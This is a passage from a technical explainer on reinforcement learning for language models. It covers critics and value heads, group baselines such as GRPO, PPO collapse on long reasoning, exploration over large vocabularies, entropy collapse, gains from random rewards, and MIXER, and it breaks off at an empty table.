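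The large vocabulary caused a further problem. Only sampled words receive a target, so nothing directly constrains the predictions for the thousands of others. The critic sometimes gave very high values to words that the actor almost never produced, and the sum over the vocabulary passed these errors on to the actor. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore penalized the spread of the critic's values around their mean over the vocabulary $\mathcal{A}$:

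$$C_t = \sum_a \left( \hat{Q}(a; y_{<t}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_b \hat{Q}(b; y_{<t}) \right)^2$$

The actor first learned from human translations by supervised training, because a random actor would have produced texts with almost no reward for the critic to learn from. The critic then learned from the actor's samples while the actor's parameters stayed frozen, which kept the actor from being updated in meaningless directions by a random critic. The two trained together only after that.

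Bahdanau and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time and recorded the best BLEU score on validation data within ten passes through the training set:

| Version | Validation BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full method | 23.16 |
| No delay in the actor | 22.88 |
| No reward shaping | 22.61 |
| No penalty on spread | 20.55 |
| Monte Carlo targets for the critic | 16.36 |
| No delay in the target critic | 8.14 |

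The paper describes the penalty as necessary for convergence, but in this comparison the model still learned without it and scored 2.6 points lower. Removing the delay in the target critic made the run fail.

The main test was German–English translation with about 153,000 sentence pairs. It included plain REINFORCE and a version that used the critic only as a baseline and kept the observed reward in the gradient.

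| Training | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.33 | 21.46 |
| REINFORCE, simple learned baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 |

Beam search, which keeps several candidate translations at each step, recovered much of what supervised training lacked under greedy decoding. The best results came from using the critic only as a baseline, which suggests that its predictions were helpful but not good enough to replace the real reward. However, actor-critic training fitted the training sentences much better than either version of REINFORCE and then overfitted, so a noisier gradient may instead have helped by preventing overfitting on this small dataset.

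Two other experiments had far more data. On English–French translation, with over 12 million examples, actor-critic training scored 30.85 with greedy decoding, compared with 29.83 for REINFORCE with the critic as baseline and 29.33 for supervised training. Both reinforcement learning methods also included a supervised term in the loss. On an artificial spelling-correction task with practically unlimited data, actor-critic training had a lower error rate than REINFORCE with the critic in three of four settings and nearly the same rate in the fourth.

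### Value heads and separate networks

A design that uses less memory and compute attaches the critic to the policy as a *value head*, an extra output layer on the same network. The critic and policy then share nearly all their parameters, so gradients from the critic's prediction error also change the layers that produce the next-token probabilities. These gradients can be large early in training, when the critic's predictions are poor. They adjust the shared layers to predict rewards better, regardless of the effect on the policy's text, and can damage a good pretrained model before it has learned anything from the reward.

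OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences used one network for both the policy and the value function. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used separate networks so that updates to the value function couldn't partly destroy the policy early in training. Their policy, value function and reward model were all the same size, either 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. They initialized the value function with the parameters of the reward model, which had already learned to score summaries.

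In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues compared separate policy and value networks with a shared network. They plotted the reward each design achieved, without giving figures in the text, and concluded that separate networks clearly did better. Because the reward was the reward model's score, the plot shows that separate networks optimized that score more effectively, not necessarily that they wrote summaries people prefer. A separate critic also takes more memory, since PPO may then need four large models loaded at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

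### The case for dropping the critic

This overhead was one reason Ahmadian and colleagues asked whether language models need a critic at all. A critic reduces noise in the gradient estimates, and they argue that a pretrained policy doesn't produce much of it. They measured how much probability a Llama model puts on its few most likely tokens after supervised training. After the first token of a response, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. With so few likely options, large, erratic gradients should be rarer than in a policy that starts from random parameters.

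To test the argument, they trained with PPO at $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with $\lambda$ and was highest at 1, where the advantage contains no bootstrapping. In their setting, accepting bias to reduce noise therefore lowered the reward.

They then compared whole methods on summarization and dialogue, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. The table gives the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the dataset's original text.

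| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, $\lambda = 1$ | Critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, 2 texts | Other text | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Leave-one-out, 4 texts | Other texts | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Comparing the two middle methods is the best test of the critic, because neither bootstraps. One uses a learned prediction for every prefix and the other uses only a running average of past rewards, yet the running average did slightly better on all three tasks. PPO's 32% with Llama is less informative, because the run may have gone wrong in a way that better settings could have prevented. That model's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE.

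The peakiness argument also weakens as texts get longer. If the top token has a probability of 0.6 at every step, the chance that ten consecutive tokens are all the top choice is only about 0.6%. A long answer therefore contains many points where sampling could have gone another way, and each adds noise. Ahmadian and colleagues used contexts of up to 512 tokens during supervised and reward-model training, and their reward models were trained on human preferences. Their results are weak evidence about reasoning texts that run to thousands of tokens.

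### Leave-one-out and group baselines

The *leave-one-out* baseline is the one Luo used for captions, the average reward of the other texts sampled for the same prompt. With $k$ texts, it is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The baseline for text $i$ excludes that text's own reward, so the gradient remains unbiased. Like a critic, the baseline adapts to the difficulty of the prompt, but it has no parameters to train and can't lag behind the policy. The drawback is that the system has to generate several texts per prompt.

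GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the mean of the whole group instead. Including a text's own reward in the mean makes little difference, since

$$R_i - b_i = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)$$

so for a fixed group size the two baselines differ only by a constant factor. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$.

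| Method | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group mean only | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

GRPO doesn't assign credit within a text, but it is otherwise close to PPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as PPO with a different advantage, since the clipping rule is the same and the KL penalty only moves from the reward to a separate term in the objective.

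Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In a group of 16 answers, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 if eight are correct and 3.87 if it is the only correct one. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.5 and 0.94. With continuous rewards, the division can also turn trivial differences into large advantages, because a group with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 gets the same advantages as one with rewards of 0 and 1. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division for similar reasons.

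DeepSeek-R1 showed in 2025 that GRPO could train a strong reasoning model. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community then largely abandoned critics, on the grounds that they use more memory, complicate the code and give unreliable predictions.

### Why critics failed on long reasoning

PPO failed on long reasoning when used with its usual settings. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that the model's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its scores fell with them. They traced the failure to the critic, particularly to initializing it from the reward model.

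A reward model is trained to score finished texts, so it tends to give an unfinished text a low score even if the policy is likely to finish it well. A critic initialized from the reward model therefore predicts values that rise along the text even when the expected reward does not. Each rise produces a positive temporal-difference error, and GAE adds up the errors from each token onward, so tokens near the beginning get the most inflated advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that training then favors early tokens over later ones, which shortens the output. The reward itself probably didn't cause the shortening, because it came from a program that checked the final answer and was unlikely to favor short texts.

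The common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ also causes a problem in long answers, because $\lambda$ shrinks the weight of a distant reward, as a discount factor does. At a distance of 100 tokens the weight is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so most positions in a long answer receive almost none of the real reward. If the critic's targets use the same $\lambda$, the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions, and its initial errors are hard to correct.

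Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

- **Value pretraining:** the system generates answers with a frozen policy and trains the critic on their final rewards until its error is low. Joint training starts only then. Bahdanau and colleagues had used the same order of steps in 2016.
- **Decoupled GAE:** the critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, while the policy's advantages keep a lower value such as 0.95.

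Yuan and colleagues tested both on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and problems from AIME, the mathematics competition:

| Method | Accuracy, 8,000-token context | Accuracy, 16,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | – |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

The improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 in the paper's summary compares scores at two different context lengths. At the same context length, the score rises from 5.6 with PPO to 41.9 with the paper's method. The method leads GRPO by six points at the shorter length and about ten at the longer one.

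The length of the critic's pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with one pretrained for 100 steps, and 25.1% with one pretrained for 150 steps. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic pretrained for 150 steps overfitted. During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning the range of the rewards and then learning which tokens improve an answer.

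Their results for the policy's own $\lambda$ differ from those of Ahmadian and colleagues. Accuracy was only 29.4% at $\lambda = 1$, but 41.9% at 0.99 and 41.3% at 0.95. A little bootstrapping helped a lot, probably because the answers were much longer and there was more noise to remove.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, developed the method further. A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long answers differently, so they tied it to the answer's length $L$:

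$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The final reward then has substantial weight over roughly the same fraction of every answer, though at this $\alpha$ the estimates for the first tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for standard PPO and 50 for DAPO, the best method without a critic. Its score fell to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without decoupled GAE, and 45 without the length adjustment. A badly trained critic was thus enough to ruin the system even with every other improvement in place. The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics in general, because VAPO also gained six points from training directly on its correct answers and five from sampling 16 answers per prompt.

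### Critics in 2026

Research in 2026 has made critics more reliable. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should therefore reach a reward of nearly 100%, and any failure would suggest a problem with the optimization. Standard PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$. Replacing its clipping rule prevented the collapse, but training became unstable again when they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99, which suggested errors in the critic.

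One cause was that the usual output layer can predict any number, although the average of rewards between 0 and 1 must itself lie between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues therefore passed its output $z$ through a function that can't leave this range:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. This removed the extreme predictions and allowed the training reward to approach one.

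They also found that a common check on critics, the share of variation in the targets that the critic explains, can mislead. Bootstrapped targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions, so this share quickly approached 100% even though training remained unstable. Monte Carlo targets gave a more reliable figure and steadier training. In Bahdanau's experiments, however, Monte Carlo targets had lowered the score by nearly seven BLEU points. Bahdanau's critic had to supply a value for every word and completely replaced the observed reward, so noise in its training probably did more harm.

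Another change was to stop rescaling the advantages in each batch to a fixed spread. As a policy approaches its best performance, its advantages and updates should shrink, but rescaling amplifies the remaining noise instead.

Qi and colleagues also revived the idea of giving the critic the reference answer. In the small test, this sped up learning, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. Pretraining the critic did not help in that test, although it had helped in VAPO, and they still trained the critic alone for 15 iterations in their larger experiments. On about 40,000 problems, the finished method outperformed Dr. GRPO when both sampled the same total number of answers. It sampled one answer per prompt, while Dr. GRPO used fewer prompts and sampled 16 answers for each.

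Wei and colleagues offer the most systematic account of when a critic is worth having. They ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, meaning the number of texts per update. Their explanation starts from how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, $\nu$ its noise scale and $B$ the batch size. The expected cosine for a single batch is then approximately

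$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the result above $c$. Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group baseline gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. The critic's gradient is better for batches of fewer than 1,500 texts, and the group baseline's is better above that.

In experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, PPO generally led at small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. GRPO drew level at 256 answers per update with a version of PPO that relied only lightly on its critic, and at about 1,000 it overtook a version that relied heavily on its critic. In longer tasks, where a model worked at a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, GRPO caught up only at about 2,000 attempts per update, the largest batch tested. The terminal experiments had only one training run per setting. The critics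 in all these comparisons had information that the model being trained did not, such as a reference solution in mathematics, so they may have been better than a typical critic.

Group baselines are still a sensible default when answers take little compute to generate and batches are large. The case for critics is strongest for long agent tasks, where each attempt takes so much compute that sampling 16 for one prompt may be impractical. Wei and colleagues found the same division when they counted total computation. A critic was worth its extra computation at small budgets, but at larger batches, once GRPO had caught up, GRPO reached comparable accuracy with less computation.

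## Exploring a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens

Critics and group baselines help evaluate only the texts that a policy samples, which are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows $10^{40}$ ten-word texts, so a run that samples ten million covers at most one in $10^{33}$.

That figure overstates the difficulty, because almost all of these texts are gibberish and a network applies what it learns in one context to similar ones. But a subtler problem remains even in choosing a single token from tens of thousands, because the size of a token's average update in a softmax policy depends on the probability the token already has.

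### Why unlikely tokens barely move

Let $z_a$ be the logit of token $a$ in some state. When the policy samples token $a'$, REINFORCE changes $z_a$ by a step size $\eta$, times the advantage of $a'$, times $\mathbf{1}[a'=a] - \pi(a)$. The average over everything the policy might sample is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_a] = \eta \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,A(a')\left(\mathbf{1}[a'=a] - \pi(a)\right) = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

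The $\pi(a)$ inside the bracket drops out because advantages average to zero under the policy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula for a policy with a separate parameter for every logit. Real networks share parameters between contexts, so the formula is only an approximate guide for them.

Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and an advantage of 0.1, while a much better one has probability 0.001 and an advantage of 1. The average update is $0.06\eta$ for the first token and $0.001\eta$ for the better one, which is sixty times smaller. Supervised training, by contrast, makes its largest update to the correct token when that token is unlikely.

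The slow start also lasts a long time. If only one token earns the reward and its initial probability $p_0$ is small, the formula implies that it needs roughly $1/(2\eta p_0)$ to $1/(\eta p_0)$ average updates in the same context to become likely. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, that is up to about 1,000 updates when $p_0$ is 0.01 and up to 100,000 when it is 0.0001. Few contexts in real text recur that often.

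### The peakiness account

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how severe the problem is by simulating the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting logits from a trained translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that the model initially ranked highest earned 1, and all others earned 0.

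REINFORCE made the target the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if the target started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, about the estimated length of a real training run. These conditions were favorable, because the reward contained no noise and the step size was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value in translation. Smaller step sizes produced no improvement.

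Meanwhile the distribution's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the policy was practically deterministic. Choshen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a trained model mostly samples outputs that already have high probability. If those earn any positive reward, REINFORCE makes them even more likely before it has found anything better.

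This can happen even when every token earns the same reward. If the top token has probability 0.9, the reward is always 1 and the step size is 0.1, sampling the top token raises its logit by 0.01, and sampling any other token lowers that logit by 0.09. The average change is zero, but nine updates in ten are increases. Most contexts come up only a few times, so in most of them the logit only increases. In 10,000 simulated distributions, a single step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

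They then trained a real German–English translation system. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1. In both cases, more reference words moved into first place in the model's ranking, mainly from second, and little changed further down. Where the pretrained model's first choice differed from the reference word, the reference word ranked fourth or lower about half the time, so the simulations suggest that reinforcement learning could not correct many of the model's errors.

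The constant-reward result shows that a gain in BLEU doesn't prove that a model learned from its reward, but it doesn't show that peakiness caused the gain. Making every distribution more peaked doesn't change the top token, so it can't change a greedy translation. It could affect beam search, which compares the probabilities of whole sentences, or some tokens may have changed rank for other reasons. The gain was only 0.4 points, and the system trained on sentences from the dataset it had already learned from, so it had little to gain from any reward.

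### Minimum risk training and a change of domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in a setting where a model had more to learn. They trained one German–English model on IWSLT14, a set of translated talks, and another on WMT15, a much larger general collection. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on IWSLT14 and tested them on it, so only the second model had to adapt to a new domain.

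Besides policy gradient training with one sample per sentence, they tested *minimum risk training* (MRT), a common method in translation at the time. MRT samples several translations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of a sentence and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$Q(y_i) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)^\alpha}$$

It then maximizes the average reward under $Q$, which is the same as minimizing the expected loss, or risk. Differentiating gives

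$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q(y_i)\left(R_i - \bar{R}_Q\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \bar{R}_Q = \sum_{j=1}^{n} Q(y_j)\,R_j$$

so MRT has a built-in baseline, the weighted average reward of the sampled translations. The usual exponent $\alpha$ is 0.005, which makes the weights nearly equal. The gradient is then close to that of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, apart from a constant factor and the clipping. Choshen and colleagues proved that MRT doesn't maximize the expected reward exactly. In a small counterexample, the best parameter value is 0.25 and MRT settles near 0.295.

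The table gives BLEU scores with beam search, averaged over three runs for the reinforcement learning methods.

| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| With rewards rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| With a running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
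| With that baseline and temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| MRT, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the references | – | 29.38 |

In the same domain, no method gained much more than half a point. When the domain changed, informative rewards raised scores by up to 4.5 points with the policy gradient and 6.7 with MRT, while a constant reward added nothing. The score of exactly 20.35 probably means that no later version of the model beat the starting one on the development data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that scores fell at the normal learning rate and rose by only 0.09 points at a tenth of it.

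The constant reward made the model more peaked. Under the change of domain, it raised the probability of the top token more than any other reinforcement learning method did, but it lowered the average probability of the reference token by 0.12. Here at least, an uninformative reward made the model more confident in the wrong words. The BLEU reward raised the average probability of the reference token by about 0.10.

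The table also shows how much it helps to allow negative rewards. BLEU is never below zero, so training can lower the probability of poor samples only after rescaling the rewards or subtracting a baseline. Lowering a sample's probability is the only direct way to raise the logits of tokens that the policy did not sample. Subtracting a baseline raised the score by nearly two points when the domain changed. Choshen and colleagues had found that centering the reward on zero sped up learning in their simulations but stopped their translation system from learning. The later result suggests that this failure was specific to their setup.

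MRT's lead is harder to interpret because MRT used five samples per sentence and the policy gradient used one. *ESRL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods at equal sample sizes, without a change of domain. On IWSLT14, REINFORCE scored 33.91 with one sample and 34.05 with five, and MRT scored 34.17 with five. So about half of the difference between five-sample MRT and one-sample REINFORCE came from the extra samples.

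The temperature of the softmax controls exploration more directly. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before sampling makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. In the same domain, a temperature of 1.2 moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, which counts against the claim that tokens are stuck there, but it didn't improve translations. When the domain changed, plain policy gradient training scored 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2, 22.62 at 1 and 23.82 at 0.8. When a model performs poorly in the new domain, extra randomness probably produces mostly bad samples.

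The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Both found small gains when a model trained further on familiar data, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer add that rewards matter when there is something new to learn. Their study doesn't show that reinforcement learning can search a large vocabulary from scratch. They say all their methods would fail from a random start, because every sampled translation would earn a reward of zero. Supervised training on the same references also did better than training with any reward, so the argument for reinforcement learning depends on tasks that have no references.

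### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Loss of variety became a central problem again once researchers trained reasoning models for thousands of steps. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They used no KL penalty and no bonus for varied output. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then continued toward zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

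Accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ followed a simple curve with two fitted constants:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

At zero entropy, the curve predicts a ceiling of $b - a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 15% of training predicted later accuracy to within about one percentage point on average. The fit is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that low entropy causes the ceiling, since any two quantities that level off together will fit such a curve. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data have shown different patterns.

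Their explanation of the fall starts from the update formula. For a small step, the change in entropy in a given state is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\right)$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens have positive advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. With two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.1, and a reward of 1 for the correct one, entropy falls by about $0.036\eta$ if the likely token is correct and rises by the same amount if the unlikely one is. A well-trained model's most likely tokens are correct more often than not, so entropy falls overall. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, the measured covariance closely tracked the loss of entropy and was larger on easier prompts.

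With a constant reward, all advantages are zero and the formula predicts no average change, so the peaking that Choshen and colleagues observed must come from the randomness of individual updates. In reasoning models, the reward itself drives the collapse. *UloRL* (2025) attributes this collapse more specifically to continued training on tokens in correct answers that the model already considers almost certain. Entropy rose when the system skipped those tokens. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that training on correct answers lowers entropy and training on wrong ones raises it, which fits the earlier finding that negative rewards helped in translation.

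Sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method removes a random selection of these tokens from the update, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to them. *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library verl, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks and includes a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit for comparison.

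| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, looser upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Later experiments have weakened the case for maximizing entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods over long runs and found that those with higher entropy did not always reach higher final accuracy. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO solved 71% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, even though its entropy fell close to zero early in training. With Clip-Cov, a method designed to prevent entropy collapse, the accuracy of a model of the same size fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as answers ran into the length limit. Almost every answer then failed, so the rewards barely differed and the model had little to learn from.

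*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, likewise found that Clip-Cov slows some collapses without solving them, and that low entropy accompanied useful learning in some runs. It recommends reading entropy together with validation scores.

### Gains from random rewards

After the constant-reward result, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested random rewards. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer raised it by 24.1. A constant reward would have had no effect here, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

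Much of the gain came from something the model already did. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, because these models either don't write code or do worse when they do.

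Coin-toss rewards favor no answer on average, so something else had to push the model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which they found raises the probability of what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports part of this account by showing that the upper clipping limit lowered entropy even with real rewards.

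Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model can reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. To test this suspicion, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach a new skill. It doesn't fully settle whether they bring out memorized answers or a useful habit, because the model may have had no better habit to use on these problems.

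*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that its training problems did not overlap with the model's training data, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy and doesn't supply a learning signal. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although that model almost never writes code. So neither the Qwen models nor their coding habit can fully explain the effect. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

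Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the starting score was very sensitive to wording, and even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, random and other weak rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

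*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already almost do. In one experiment, a string of random tokens replaced the question. Training with an ordinary mathematics instruction around the string had a very different effect from training on the string alone. The instruction was apparently enough to elicit mathematical behavior, which random updates could then strengthen.

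### Whether training only sharpens the base model

These results raised the suspicion that reinforcement learning adds no ability and only makes a model produce its better answers more often. The main test uses *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that reasoning models beat their base models at $k = 1$, but that the base models caught up at large $k$ and sometimes overtook them.

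Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 6%, but with 256 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The update formula makes this outcome likely because common solutions receive most of the reinforcement.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved every one of them within 64 attempts. But it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, so the problems were not at the edge of its ability. The paper also found that short training mostly fixed the format of the answers, while longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself.

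The most detailed test so far is evidence against a simple version of the sharpening view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. If training only sharpened the base model, sampling whole answers in proportion to a power of their original probability should give a similar gain. Using the fourth power raised accuracy by two to four points on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The sampling is approximate, though, and it produced more answers that broke off or repeated themselves, so a better sampler might help more.

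Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was in about 4% of the text. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Inserting the base model's own top choice at such positions, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. So training had moved different tokens into first place at a small number of important points, which Choshen and colleagues had found very difficult for tokens that started below second place. This experiment doesn't show how low those tokens had started, which would indicate how much searching the training had done.

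The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The mixed system also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the gain in accuracy did not require the trained model's loss of variety.

Cui and colleagues similarly attribute the ceiling to the collapse of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself. But more variety doesn't help with a problem the model never solves in any feasible number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need some outside structure before a model can learn from rewards, and proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, to provide it.

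## Starting from a trained language model

Reinforcement learning strengthens text that a policy already writes at least occasionally, so its results depend heavily on the model it starts from. Ranzato and colleagues illustrated this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses among at each step. A good language model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, while a model with random parameters has a perplexity close to the size of its vocabulary, about 10,000.

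This difference largely decides whether the policy finds any reward. ROUGE-2, the reward for headlines, counts pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the human reference. A policy that chooses evenly among 10,000 words has a 1 in 100 million chance of writing a given pair at a given position. If it chooses evenly among 50 words that include the right ones, the chance is 1 in 2,500. Nearly all of the random policy's headlines therefore score zero, so REINFORCE has almost no rewarded headlines to make more likely.

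### MIXER

Ranzato's method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts with ordinary supervised training and then hands the text over to reinforcement learning a few words at a time:

1. The model trains on human texts with cross-entropy alone, for 20 passes through the data on headlines and captions and 25 on translation.
2. Cross-entropy training continues on all but the last $\Delta$ words of each text, where $\Delta$ is two or three. The model writes those last words itself, the finished text receives its score, and REINFORCE updates the model on the words it wrote. This stage lasts five passes.
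3. The boundary moves $\Delta$ words earlier for another five passes, and so on until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

At stage $k$, with the boundary at $m = T - k\Delta$, the loss is

$$L_k(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;-\; (R - b)\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the human text up to position $m$ followed by the model's own words, and training treats $R - b$ as a constant. In the first stage, the policy writes only the last two words of a human headline. Only those words can change the score, so the method makes credit assignment easier as well as exploration. Headlines had at most 15 words, so the boundary reached the beginning after seven or eight stages.

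The table compares MIXER with cross-entropy training and with the earlier remedy for exposure bias, which mixes the model's own words into the training prefixes but uses no reward. All scores were computed with greedy decoding.

| Training | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
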